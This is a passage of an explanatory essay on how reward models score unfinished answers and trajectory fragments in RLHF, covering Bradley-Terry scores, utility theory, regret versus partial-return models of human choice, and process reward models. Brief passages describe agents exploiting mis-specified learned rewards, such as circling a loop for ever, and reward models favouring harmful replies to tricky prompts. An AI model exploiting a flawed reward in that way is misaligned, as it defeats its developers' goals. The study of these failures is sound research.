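Like any value in reinforcement learning, the expected final score of a partial answer depends on which writer or policy finishes it. Temporally coherent models learn from the answers in their training data, so their forecasts may be wrong for a different writer or policy.

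Nikulkov tested this by training models on each of three preference datasets and evaluating them on all three. On average, a model trained on a different dataset was about 11 percentage points less accurate than the model trained on the test dataset's own training split. The loss was about the same on first halves as on full answers, so changing the dataset hurt the forecasts no more than the final scores. But the datasets differ in their prompts and standards of judgement as well as their writers, so the test can't isolate the effect of changing who finishes the answer.

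A second test used a temporally coherent model as the critic in PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. With no further training of this critic, PPO reached about the same final quality as with an ordinary critic trained throughout, and it used 27% less peak memory and 19% less time per step. The test was lenient because, under the settings used, the critic's estimates served only as a baseline to subtract from the final reward, where bad estimates add only noise.

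An experiment with empty prefixes, where each model starts from the prompt alone, isolates the effect better. In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) had five language models answer each of 4,000 prompts 32 times. They averaged a reward model's scores for each language model on each prompt, then trained a linear model for each language model to predict its average from the prompt alone. With one of the reward models they tested, the predictions explained between 46% and 59% of the variation on new prompts. Sending each prompt to the language model with the highest predicted score worked better than choosing the model with the best average for that type of prompt. The expected score from a given starting point therefore depends on which model continues from it, and the differences between models are partly predictable.

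Hasanaliyev and colleagues point out that, in theory, this might not have worked. Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, so the expected score for a prompt is arbitrary, and only comparisons between language models on the same prompt are safe.

### Remaining errors in the forecasts

Nikulkov also checked whether the scores are averages of the final score. Early in an answer, they were too low for answers that people preferred and too high for answers that people rejected. This pattern can occur even when the scores are correct averages. The correct forecast for the half-written report, 0.44, is too low for every report that ends at 1.0 and too high for every report that ends at 0.2.

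Another check, however, did reveal a fault. If intermediate scores were true conditional expectations of the final score, their errors couldn't be predicted from the scores themselves. In Nikulkov's data, the final score minus the intermediate score was positively correlated with the intermediate score, so high scores tended to rise further and low scores tended to fall further. The intermediate scores were too moderate, and Nikulkov concludes that they are only approximately conditional expectations.

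### The probability of ending up preferred

Rashid and colleagues instead extend preferences to prefixes by giving each prefix the label of its whole answer, as described in the previous section. According to their Lemma 2, the gap between two prefix scores should then give the probability that the answer completed from one prefix will be preferred to the answer completed from the other.

The difference from an expected score can be large. Suppose prefix A always leads to an answer that scores 0. Prefix B leads to an answer that scores +2 with probability 0.9, and to one that scores −20 with probability 0.1. B's expected score is

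$$0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times (-20) = -0.2$$

so A is better on average. But the chance that people will prefer the answer from B is

$$0.9\,\sigma(2) + 0.1\,\sigma(-20) \approx 0.9 \times 0.881 + 0 \approx 0.79$$

On Rashid and colleagues' reading, B is therefore the better prefix, with a score 1.34 above A's.

Both methods average over endings, but Lemma 2 first passes each ending's score through the logistic function, which flattens extreme scores. If B's bad ending scored −200 instead of −20, B's expected score would fall to −18.2, but its chance of being preferred would still be 79%.

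Nikulkov's accuracy figures can't show which reading is right. They measure how often the model picks the eventual winner of a pair from the two first halves, and a model that estimated only the probability of winning could be equally accurate.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies a more general form of this problem, in which people's choices depend on "hidden context", meaning anything that affects those choices but is missing from the reward model's input. The main example is the identity of the person judging. For instance, a college-advice chatbot learns from its users whether to mention a grant for low-income students. Most users have high incomes and slightly prefer other content, while a minority would benefit greatly from hearing about the grant. Mentioning it has the higher average utility, but Bradley-Terry training teaches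 the chatbot to leave it out.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs, Bradley-Terry training ranks options by their average probability of being preferred to the other options. Voting theorists call this the Borda count. When prefixes inherit the labels of whole answers, the unseen continuation is a hidden context, so the result applies to prefixes too. They also show that the Borda count and the average produce the same ranking if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option. In the example above, the two rankings differ because A's outcome is certain and B's is a gamble.

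They also propose that the model predict a distribution of scores for each option. On data that mixed judgements of helpfulness with judgements of harmlessness, a standard reward model favoured the harmful response for 25.1% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. The figure was 13.4% for a model that predicted distributions and ranked responses by a very pessimistic estimate from each. A similar model for prefixes could show that B rarely leads to disaster but sometimes does, which a single score can't show.

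The two readings also agree if a finished answer can only be right or wrong. The final score is then 1 or 0, and its average is the probability of success. In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) label every prefix of a correct solution 1 and every prefix of an incorrect solution 0, and train a model to predict the label. They stress that a label of 1 means only that this particular continuation succeeded, not that every step so far is correct. They also keep retraining the model as the policy that writes the solutions changes.

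With a 0.6-billion-parameter language model, their method scored 39.1 on ProcessBench, compared with 27.8 and 25.4 for two earlier methods that used only labels for whole solutions. The scores it gives to prefixes are not exact probabilities, because the training objective is designed to push successful and unsuccessful prefixes apart.

### What Lemma 2 leaves out

The proof of Lemma 2 assumes that a flexible enough reward model can match every probability of winning. A flexible network isn't sufficient for this, because a difference of scores always places prefixes in a single order. Consider three prefixes, each with three equally likely endings:

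| Prefix | Possible final scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| C | 20, 40, 90 | 50 |
| D | 10, 60, 80 | 50 |
| E | 30, 50, 70 | 50 |

Any two of these endings differ by at least 10 points, so people almost always choose the higher-scoring one. C's answer beats D's in five of the nine combinations, D's beats E's in five, and E's beats C's in five. Lemma 2 would require C to score above D, D above E, and E above C, which is impossible. The best fit gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for each pair instead of 56%. The error is small here, and the Borda result still holds, but the equation in Lemma 2 is exact only when the probabilities fit a single scale.

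Rashid and colleagues' Theorem 3 concerns the text that a language model writes under the guidance of these scores. The optimal policy in RLHF, when training also penalises departures from the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(y \mid x)}$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the reward. Theorem 3 states that guided writing chooses each token according to a ratio of two such policies:

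$$\pi(y^i \mid x, y^{1:i-1}) \propto \frac{\pi_i(y^{1:i} \mid x)}{\pi_{i-1}(y^{1:i-1} \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the policy that RLHF would produce if answers stopped after $i$ tokens. The numerator and denominator come from different policies, so the guided text generally doesn't follow any single RLHF policy. Rashid and colleagues accept this as a compromise because choosing each token exactly would require summing over every possible continuation.

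Carrying out that sum on paper shows what prefix score would reproduce the RLHF policy exactly:

$$\frac{1}{\beta} \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[\, e^{\beta r(y \mid x)} \;\big|\; x, y^{1:i} \big]$$

This is a third way to extend final scores to prefixes. The table shows all three applied to the earlier example, with A's score set to zero.

| Score of a prefix | A | B | Better prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
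| Expected final score | 0 | −0.2 | A |
| Probability of ending up preferred, as a Bradley-Terry score | 0 | +1.34 | B |
| Score that reproduces the RLHF policy, with $\beta = 1$ | 0 | +1.89 | B |

B has the higher expected score in the last row because the RLHF policy would write the ending, and it would almost never produce one worth −20. If the original model finishes the answer, the 10% risk of that ending remains. Whether A or B has the higher expected score therefore depends on which model continues.

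### Whether preferences support an average

The expected score rejects B because of the ending worth −20, so the size of that number matters. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out in the 1940s when it makes sense to average such numbers. They considered a person choosing between gambles and set out four conditions:

- The person can compare any two gambles.
- The preferences contain no cycles.
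- If one gamble is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some mixture of the best and worst is exactly as good as the middle one.
- Mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, doesn't reverse the preference between them.

If the preferences meet these conditions, we can assign each outcome a number, called its utility, such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. Only the zero point and the unit of the scale are arbitrary.

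These utilities describe which gambles the person would accept. If the endings have utilities of 2, 0 and −20, the person would choose B over a guaranteed 0 only if the chance of the good ending exceeded 10/11, or about 91%. B's chance is 90%, so the person would choose A.

Annotators compare finished answers that they can read in full, rather than gambles, so reward model scores are not utilities of this kind. If they were, this argument would support the expected-score view, because an unfinished answer is a gamble over finished ones. The unit of a Bradley-Terry score comes from how inconsistent annotators' choices are. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) makes this explicit in a derivation where a judge perceives the true gap between two answers plus random noise with a logistic distribution, and picks whichever answer seems better. With a gap of 2, people choose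 the worse answer about 12% of the time, and with a gap of 20, about once in 500 million comparisons. No dataset could measure such a low rate directly, so a score of −20 must come from adding up smaller gaps between other answers or from the network's extrapolation.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that how consistently people choose one answer over another is a poor measure of how much the difference matters. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with it, and accurate medical advice to dangerous advice. The Bradley-Terry model assigns both improvements about the same score gap, although the improvement in medical advice matters far more.

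They also prove that no algorithm that learns only which of two answers is better can always identify the language model a developer would prefer. Two developers may agree on which answer is better in every pair, for every prompt, and still disagree about which prompts matter most. Their comparisons would be identical, so the algorithm would have to choose the same model for both.

The same argument applies to prefixes. Suppose one reader assigns the three endings utilities of 2, 0 and −20, and another assigns them 2, 0 and −5. Both rank the finished answers in the same order, but the second reader's average for B is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 5 = 1.3, so this reader prefers B to A. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, 2024) observes that a reward model only needs to put answers in the right order. That is enough to choose the best of several finished answers,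 but averages also depend on the distances between the scores.

To measure those distances, Whitfill and Slocum asked five annotators how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one, in more than 25,000 pairs. The amounts didn't follow the logistic distribution that they argue the Bradley-Terry model implies. A model trained on the amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on ordinary comparisons. This figure probably overstates the advantage, because only the first model was trained to predict amounts.

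A more direct experiment used pairs of models that differed on just three prompts, so annotators could say which model they preferred overall. Training on the stated payments favoured the model annotators preferred in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on ordinary comparisons. The payments were hypothetical, but they seem to contain information about importance that the comparisons lacked.

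The best reply is that people's errors can reveal how strongly they prefer one answer to another. Skalse and colleagues found that error-free comparisons reveal little more than the order of the options, while comparisons with logistic noise also reveal the distances between them, because people make more mistakes when two options are close. If the noise is exactly logistic, and people's errors depend on the same utilities that guide their choices between gambles, then Bradley-Terry scores can be averaged. Both readers in the example would choose the answer worth 0 over the bad ending almost every time, but the reader who assigns the bad ending −5 would choose it by mistake about once in 150 comparisons.

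Skalse and colleagues warn that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on having unlimited data. Whitfill and Slocum's payments are evidence against the logistic form, and the spelling example suggests that errors depend on how easy a difference is to see as well as how much it matters. Developers could avoid both assumptions by asking people to choose between gambles over finished answers. Skalse and colleagues show that such choices determine the total reward of each outcome up to a zero point and a unit, which is enough to compute an average.

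The objection also applies to finished answers. RLHF trains a language model to maximise its average reward over many prompts and possible answers, so it already averages Bradley-Terry scores. Anyone who accepts that practice has little reason to reject averaging over the endings of one answer. The problem disappears when an answer can only be right or wrong, as in much of mathematics and programming, because there is then only one difference between scores, and its size depends only on the choice of unit.

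## The view that judgements of fragments mix goals with forecasts

The methods in the previous section start from judgements of finished answers and work backwards to a score for each prefix. Developers can also ask people directly which of two unfinished fragments is better. Researchers often do this with simulated robots and games, where a whole task may take too long to watch.

On this view, a person's judgement of a fragment mixes what they want with what they expect to happen after the fragment ends. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, compare two clips of a car. In the first, the car races towards a brick wall, and the clip stops just before the crash. In the second, the car escapes a crash and only scrapes the wall. Knox and colleagues suspect that most people would prefer the second clip, even though it is the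 only one that shows any damage, because they can see that the car in the first is about to crash.

### Three models of the choice

To learn a reward function from such choices, developers need a model of how people make them. The three models below all use the logistic formula from the first section, so the chance that a person picks fragment $h$ over fragment $h'$ is $\sigma(\text{score}(h) - \text{score}(h'))$. They differ in how they score a fragment with states $s_0, \ldots, s_T$ and actions $a_0, \ldots, a_{T-1}$.

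Partial return is the sum of the rewards inside the fragment:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t)$$

Christiano, Leike and colleagues popularised this model in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). A person who followed it would ignore everything after the last frame and choose the car that is about to crash.

Cumulative advantage is the sum of the optimal advantages of the actions in the fragment:

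$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} A^*(s_t, a_t)$$

Knox and colleagues proposed this model and work with the negative of the sum, which they call regret. A fragment with no mistakes has zero regret. If the result of each action is certain, a step's advantage is its reward plus the change in optimal value, and the values in the middle of the fragment cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big[r(s_t, a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)\big] = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t) + V^*(s_T) - V^*(s_0)$$

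The score therefore includes how much the situation improved or worsened, and for the car heading into the wall it worsened a great deal.

Bootstrapped return is the model of Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*. It adds to the partial return an estimate of the reward still to come:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T)$$

Here $V$ is the person's own estimate and may be wrong. The regret model instead uses $V^*$, and so assumes that the person knows how the environment works and what the best policy would achieve in it.

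The models also differ when luck affects the result. Under partial return and bootstrapped return, buying a lottery ticket that wins scores higher than not buying one. Under regret, the purchase is a mistake even if the ticket wins, because regret measures the decision rather than the outcome.

### The treasure grid

Marklund and Van Roy illustrate the difference with a robot that should reach a treasure as quickly as possible. Fragment A shows it taking one step left, and fragment B shows it taking two steps right. The person comparing them may believe that the left edge of the grid is a dead end, or that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right.

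For example, suppose a robot starts in cell 2 of a row of eight cells, with the treasure in cell 8. Each step subtracts 1 from the reward and reaching the treasure adds 10. Fragment A ends in cell 1 and fragment B in cell 4. A person who thinks the left edge is a dead end counts seven steps to the treasure from cell 1 and four from cell 4, so they value those cells at 3 and 6. A person who thinks the grid wraps around believes that one more step left from cell 1 reaches the treasure, so they value the cells at 9 and 6.

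| Score | Dead end: A | Dead end: B | Wraps around: A | Wraps around: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| Cumulative advantage | −2 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Bootstrapped return | 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

Under partial return, both people choose A with a probability of 0.73, since A has the higher total reward so far. Under cumulative advantage and bootstrapped return, the person who believes in the dead end chooses B with a probability of 0.88, and the person who believes in wrapping chooses A with a probability of 0.98. These two models give the same probabilities here because both fragments start in the same cell, so the starting value cancels.

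A learning algorithm would infer different goals from the same choices under these two models. Suppose the grid doesn't wrap around, the algorithm has the true layout, and the person who believes in wrapping chooses A. The regret model assumes that the person also knows the true layout, so an algorithm using it can explain the choice only by assigning a high reward to the left end, which is the wrong goal. An algorithm using bootstrapped return can instead attribute the choice to the person's expectation that good things follow from cell 1. It can store that expectation in $V$, keep the correct reward in $r$, and send the robot right.

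A single choice can't show which explanation is correct, but other comparisons can. For example, the same person could compare two fragments that both end in cell 4, one after one step and the other after two. The person expects the same things to happen after cell 4 in both cases, so under bootstrapped return that expectation can't affect the choice. The shorter fragment's return is higher by exactly the penalty for one step, and a person who believes in the dead end would also choose it.

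### Evidence that people look ahead

Marklund and Van Roy cite an early sign of such forecasts in the work of Christiano and colleagues, who fitted reward functions with the partial return model but still got functions that expressed anticipated rewards. We would expect this if people choose by looking ahead, because a model without a term for the future can only represent people's expectations as reward. The evidence is indirect, though, since a neural network might also learn to reward behaviour that usually comes before success just because the two often appear in the same clips.

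Knox and colleagues built a delivery game to test the idea on people. On a ten-by-ten grid, a van earns 50 for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ends the game. Each move costs 1 on ordinary road and 2 on brick, and some cells hold a coin worth 1 or a roadblock that costs 1. Participants learned these amounts as sums of money and practised driving the van. Each then judged 40 to 50 pairs of fragments, most of them three moves long, and could also answer "same" or "can't tell". The researchers chose many of the pairs because partial return and regret disagree on them.

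They recruited 143 people online. They removed 58 for poor scores on a comprehension test and another 35 for preferring a fragment in which the van hit a sheep. The remaining 50 supplied 1,812 preferences.

Knox and colleagues tested whether people considered more than the rewards inside a fragment. They held the difference in partial return fixed and checked whether people's choices correlated with the change in state value from the start of each fragment to its end. If people judged by partial return alone, this change would have had no effect. The correlation was at least 0.3 (p < 0.0001) at both values of the partial return difference that had enough data for the test.

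They also compared how well each model predicted the preferences. Guessing at random gives an average loss of 0.693, and lower is better. Partial return scored 0.620 and regret 0.573. These are modest improvements, partly because any answer of "same" gives even a perfect model a loss of 0.693. A more flexible model, with separate adjustable weights for the starting state's value, the partial return and the final state's value, scored 0.548. All the state values were optimal values calculated from the game's true rewards.

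| Model | Weight on starting value | Weight on partial return | Weight on final value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bootstrapped return, with optimal values | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Regret | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Best fit to people's choices | −0.53 | 1 | 0.94 |

People gave the final state almost as much weight as the rewards they saw the van collect, which is strong evidence against the partial return model. The fitted weight on the starting state is about halfway between those of the other two models, so people seem to have allowed somewhat for how good the van's starting position was, but less than the regret model requires.

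When Knox and colleagues learned reward functions from preferences, the regret model needed fewer preferences than partial return did. With training sets of roughly 18 to 90 preferences, it led to near-optimal driving more often. It also matched or beat a model that added the optimal value of the final state to partial return. That model is a version of bootstrapped return, but the comparison doesn't fully test bootstrapped return, because the model was built on the assumption that people's estimates of the final state's value were correct, instead of learning those estimates.

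These participants were unusually well prepared to look ahead. They had practised the game, knew every reward, and had passed an attention test that most recruits failed or would have failed. People who judge fragments of an unfamiliar task may look ahead less, or less accurately. The participants were also given a goal, so the study shows how people use a known goal to choose between fragments, not what they would have wanted without instructions.

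### Mistaking advantage for reward

If people judge by regret, developers who assume partial return have been misreading their data. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) work out the consequences in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*. Training fits a function whose sum over each fragment explains the choices. If the choices come from summed advantages, training produces the optimal advantage function, which the developers then use as a reward.

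The mistake is harmless if the advantage function is exact. The best action in every state has an advantage of zero and no action has a higher one, so the best policy is the same as under the true reward. The advantage function is the true reward plus potential-based shaping, described in an earlier section, with the optimal value as the potential. Using it as the reward can also speed up learning, because the agent sees immediately which actions are good. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy have shown, however, that confusing value itself with reward can cause severe misalignment.

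Errors in the learned function can still cause problems. Suppose the true advantages around some loop in the grid add up to −0.2, but the learned ones add up to +0.1. An agent that treats the learned advantages as reward will circle the loop for ever instead of finishing the task. An agent that takes the action with the highest learned advantage in each state doesn't add them up, so it has no such incentive. The two methods performed differently in 75 of 1,080 simulated runs. In 73 of those 75, the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which method would do better.

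A related problem affects partial return even when people do judge by it. If all the fragments in a comparison have the same length, adding a constant to every reward changes no choice, but it can reverse the goal. For example, a robot that loses 1 per step should hurry to the treasure, but if a constant is added so that it gains 1 per step, it should never arrive. In the delivery game, Knox and colleagues first collected 1,437 preferences without any fragments that ended early. On a scale where random driving scores 0 and optimal driving about 1, the partial return model's reward function led to a score of −12.7, compared with 0.999 for the regret model's. Adding comparisons with fragments that ended early solved most of the problem for partial return.

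The same reinterpretation applies to chatbots. Developers usually treat the score learned from preferences between replies as a reward, and train the chatbot to maximise it for each reply separately. This is an odd way to use a reward, because it ignores the rest of the conversation. But if annotators judge a reply partly by where it will lead, the score is an advantage, and choosing the reply with the highest advantage is the correct policy for the whole conversation. Knox and colleagues point out that the training code would be identical. The meaning of the score would differ, because an advantage already includes a forecast of the later turns. Their evidence that people look ahead comes from grid games, though, and annotators who compare chatbot replies may think much less about what the user will say next.

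### The Alignment Theorem

Marklund and Van Roy's main result states when choices between fragments reveal a person's goals even if the person's forecasts are wrong. It rests on two axioms:

- **Reward representation.** Some reward function expresses the person's preferences between whole futures, including gambles over futures. The person prefers whichever has the higher expected total reward.
- **Alignment.** The person has one picture of how the world works and how the agent will behave. The person prefers fragment $h$ to fragment $h'$ exactly when they would prefer the future that starts with $h$ and continues according to this picture to the future that starts with $h'$ and continues in the same way.

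The picture can be inaccurate, but it must imply that the effects of a fragment eventually fade, so that the long-run share of time in each state doesn't depend on the starting point.

Given these axioms, the Alignment Theorem has two parts. First, there is a pair of functions $(r, V)$ such that the person prefers $h$ to $h'$, or is indifferent, exactly when the bootstrapped return of $h$ is at least as high as that of $h'$. Second, for every such pair, $r$ expresses the person's preferences between whole futures.

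The theorem separates goals from beliefs because a person's beliefs about the future affect a fragment's score only through its last state, while their goals affect it through the rewards at every step. When two fragments end in the same state, the beliefs cancel and the comparison depends only on the goals. For Alice, who chose vegetables over ice cream in the first section, we would compare two evenings that leave her equally healthy, one with vegetables and one with ice cream. If she picks the ice cream, she had been eating vegetables for her health.

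Such comparisons also reveal how large the rewards are, which ordinary rankings of finished answers could not. Suppose a person is indifferent between 100 rounds of a middling action and a fragment with 60 rounds of the best action and 40 of the worst, where both end in the same state. The middling reward must then lie 60% of the way from the worst to the best. A long fragment works like a gamble, with the share of rounds spent on each action replacing its probability, so the sizes of the rewards can be inferred even if the person never compares actual gambles or makes random errors.

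The table shows when, according to Marklund and Van Roy, an algorithm with unlimited data would learn a reward function that matches the person's goals. For people who choose by cumulative advantage, the table assumes that the algorithm itself knows how the environment works.

| How people choose | Algorithm assumes partial return | Algorithm assumes cumulative advantage | Algorithm assumes bootstrapped return |
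|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage, correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage, wrong beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

Bootstrapped return is the safest of the three assumptions. It includes partial return as the special case where $V$ is zero everywhere, so in principle it can still describe people's judgements if they ignore what happens after a fragment ends.

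### Testing the assumptions

The theorem establishes what the choices would reveal if people chose in this way, but not whether they do. Marklund and Van Roy tested their learning method only on simulated choosers that followed the bootstrapped return model. Two of these choosers had the same goal, for a robot to reach a particular corner of a five-by-five grid, but one wrongly believed that the grid wrapped around. The method recovered the same reward from both, which confirms that it works when the model is true. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a reward scale from 0 to 1. That is many for a grid of 25 cells, but the experiment excluded pairs of fragments with the same last state, and learning was faster with only such pairs.

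Knox and colleagues' finding that people partly allow for the starting state seems to contradict the model, but it may do little harm. Suppose people subtract a share $c$ of the starting value. Their score can then be rearranged:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t + V(s_T) - c\,V(s_0) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big[r_t + c\,V(s_{t+1}) - c\,V(s_t)\big] + (1 - c)\,V(s_T)$$

This is again a bootstrapped return, with a reward that includes potential-based shaping. If finished states have a value of zero, the shaping doesn't change the best policy, even if $V$ is mistaken.

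The rearrangement works only if people respond to where the robot ended up, whereas regret in the strict sense concerns where a move should have led. Suppose the robot in cell 1 of the treasure grid steps left and bumps into the edge. A person who still believes that the grid wraps around, and who judges only the decision, would call this a perfect move with an advantage of zero and give stepping right an advantage of −2. An agent that maximised these numbers would push against the edge forever. This is why the table's row for wrong beliefs contains only failures.

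The assumption that people have a single picture of the future is harder to defend, because they learn about an agent by watching it. If one robot walks straight to cell 4 and another wanders there, a person may expect the second to keep wandering. The two fragments end in the same state, but the person imagines different continuations, so the forecasts no longer cancel. The algorithm would then treat a low opinion of the robot's skill as a dislike of wandering. Marklund and Van Roy suggest an extension in which people revise their beliefs as they watch, but their theorem doesn't cover it. The problem is likely to be worse for text, since readers can infer a lot from a few clumsy paragraphs about how the writer will handle the rest.

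The requirement that effects fade also excludes some important cases. A robot that breaks a vase or injures someone changes the future permanently, and a person who expects such damage to last violates the axiom. Finally, the theorem determines the reward only up to a scale factor and an added constant. The constant makes no difference in futures that never end, but in a task that can end early it brings back the problem of the robot that avoids arriving, unless developers treat the finished state as continuing for ever with a fixed reward.

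### Changing the answer by changing the question

If people can judge a fragment with or without considering what follows it, developers may be able to influence which they do. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this with the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. All participants learned the same rewards, and the researchers changed only how they asked for judgements. Each experiment had a control group and two other groups, one that the researchers tried to move towards partial return and one towards regret.

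| Intervention | People per group | Moved towards partial return? | Moved towards regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the partial return or regret of each fragment | 39 to 43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training people to judge by one of them | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| The same training, followed by judgements in a new game | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| Changing only the wording of the question | 9 | Yes (p < 0.05) | Not significantly |

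The control group in the last experiment answered "Which path do you prefer?" The other groups answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The wording had a small effect. In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the van to a random place, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" so that people would consider where the van ended up, but the only significant shift was instead towards judging the quality of the decision.

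After training, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked participants how often they agreed with the rule they had learned. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 4.2 for partial return and 6.3 for regret. In the experiment with the new game, the untrained control group followed regret more closely than the group trained in partial return followed partial return. Regret training had no measurable effect there, perhaps because people were already close to following regret. The researchers also suggest fatigue, and people in the regret group did report more difficulty concentrating.

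The groups were small, and the researchers excluded participants unevenly. In the main training experiment, they removed 9 of 19 recruits from each of the control and partial return groups for poor comprehension or attention, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. Some of the difference between groups could therefore reflect who remained.

### Constructed preferences or an ambiguous question

The form of a question can change the preference people express. In experiments from the early 1970s, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of gambles, one with a good chance of a small prize and the other with a small chance of a large one. Many people chose the gamble with the likelier prize but set a higher price on the other. Slovic later argued that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, rather than reporting one they already have, and that the form of the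 question influences the result.

If fragment preferences are constructed in this sense, there may be no underlying goal for an algorithm to recover. But Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' results have a simpler explanation: the question "Which path do you prefer?" is ambiguous. One path can have the better score so far but worse prospects, so someone can name one path when asked about immediate outcomes and the other when asked about decision-making without contradicting themselves. This explanation fits the training experiment especially well, because each trained group also got a different question with a correct answer. One group had to say which path had the highest score so far, and the other which had the highest possible final score.

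In Lichtenstein and Slovic's gambles, by contrast, choosing a gamble and pricing it are supposed to measure the same thing. To show that people construct their preferences in the delivery game, researchers would need to ask about one well-defined quantity in two ways and get conflicting rankings. The experiment that displayed scores comes closest. Everyone in it answered the same question, "Which shows better behavior?", and nobody told them to use the displayed numbers, yet the numbers changed their choices. But they may have taken the display as a hint about what the question meant, or used it to avoid a difficult calculation.

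The agreement ratings are also evidence against pure construction. People who had just learned to judge by partial return, and had practised it with feedback, still often disagreed with the rule. They seem to have kept their own opinions about which path was better despite the training.

The experiments can't settle the question for ordinary annotation. The researchers gave participants in the delivery game their goals, so those goals had little room to change. Someone comparing two half-written essays has no list of rewards to consult and may well work out what they want from the essay while reading. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues draw on other research to suggest that developers should treat human feedback as survey responses, which depend on how the questions are asked.

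Developers can at least remove the ambiguity by asking a reader of the half-written report how good the existing pages are and, separately, how good the finished report is likely to be. A reader who admires the pages but doubts the writer would rate the first highly and the second poorly, whereas a single question would have produced one number somewhere between the two.

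## The view that steps are judged by a standard of their own

A reader of the half-written report can check its figures without guessing how the report will end. On the fourth view, an intermediate score should record that kind of judgement. Whether a step is right or acceptable doesn't depend on what happens later. If the writer divides when they should have multiplied, they have made a mistake even if an editor catches it.

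### Two meanings of "process reward"

Gadetsky and colleagues were right to warn that "process reward model" has two meanings, because the two can give opposite verdicts on the same step. Let $x$ be a problem and $y_{1:t}$ the first $t$ steps of a solution. On one meaning, the model estimates whether the latest step is correct:

$$P(c_t = 1 \mid x, y_{1:t})$$

Here $c_t$ is 1 if step $t$ is true and follows from what came before, and 0 otherwise. On the other meaning, the model estimates the chance of eventual success if policy $\pi$ continues:

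$$V^{\pi}(x, y_{1:t}) = P_{\pi}(\text{final answer correct} \mid x, y_{1:t})$$

A judge of correctness and a forecaster of success both give probabilities, but a written step is already either correct or incorrect, so a perfect judge would always give 0 or 1. Any number in between reflects the judge's uncertainty. Even a perfect forecaster could put the chance of success at 0.8, because the rest of the solution hasn't been written yet. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), by Zhang, Zheng and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team, reserves the name "process reward model" for judges of correctness and calls the forecasters value models. Not everyone follows this usage. *StepWiser* (2025), for example, trains a judge of reasoning steps on labels that come from verified final answers.

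Suppose a language model is solving algebra problems. In one attempt it writes 7 × 8 = 54, but because it usually checks its arithmetic, it still reaches the right answer from there 80% of the time. In another it correctly expands a product into forty terms, but then loses track of the terms and fails 90% of the time.

| Step | Correct? | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 7 × 8 = 54, usually repaired later | No | 0.8 |
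| Correct expansion into forty terms | Yes | 0.1 |

A search procedure that only needs the right answer should continue from the arithmetic slip, whereas a teacher marking the working should give credit to the expansion. *VersaPRM* (2025), which covers many subjects besides mathematics, marks steps as the teacher would. A step can earn the top grade even if it leads in the wrong direction, provided the approach is logical.

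If a stronger model takes over after the expansion, the chance of success could rise from 0.1 to 0.9, although the expansion is the same and was correct all along. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) make this the central argument of *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*. They regard correctness as a property of the written reasoning, so it shouldn't depend on which model continues it.

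### When the two standards agree

The two standards give every prefix the same score if errors can never be repaired and correct prefixes always succeed. The chance of success is then 1 before the first error and 0 from that error on.

The two standards agree exactly only for a solver who always succeeds from a correct prefix and never recovers from an error. An empty page contains no errors, so this solver also succeeds from the start and never makes a mistake. Errors can then appear only in text that someone else wrote, and the solver must be unable to cross them out and start again. The best possible solver doesn't meet the second condition, since it would recover from any error and have a chance of success of 1 everywhere.

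Some methods nevertheless build in part of the assumption. One is conditional reward modelling, which Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Linking Process to Outcome*. They say that a solution enters a "wrong state" when it can no longer yield the correct answer. A model estimates $h(t)$, the probability that step $t$ enters a wrong state given that no earlier step did. The probability that the solution is still sound after $t$ steps is then

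$$S(t) = \prod_{k=1}^{t} \big(1 - h(k)\big)$$

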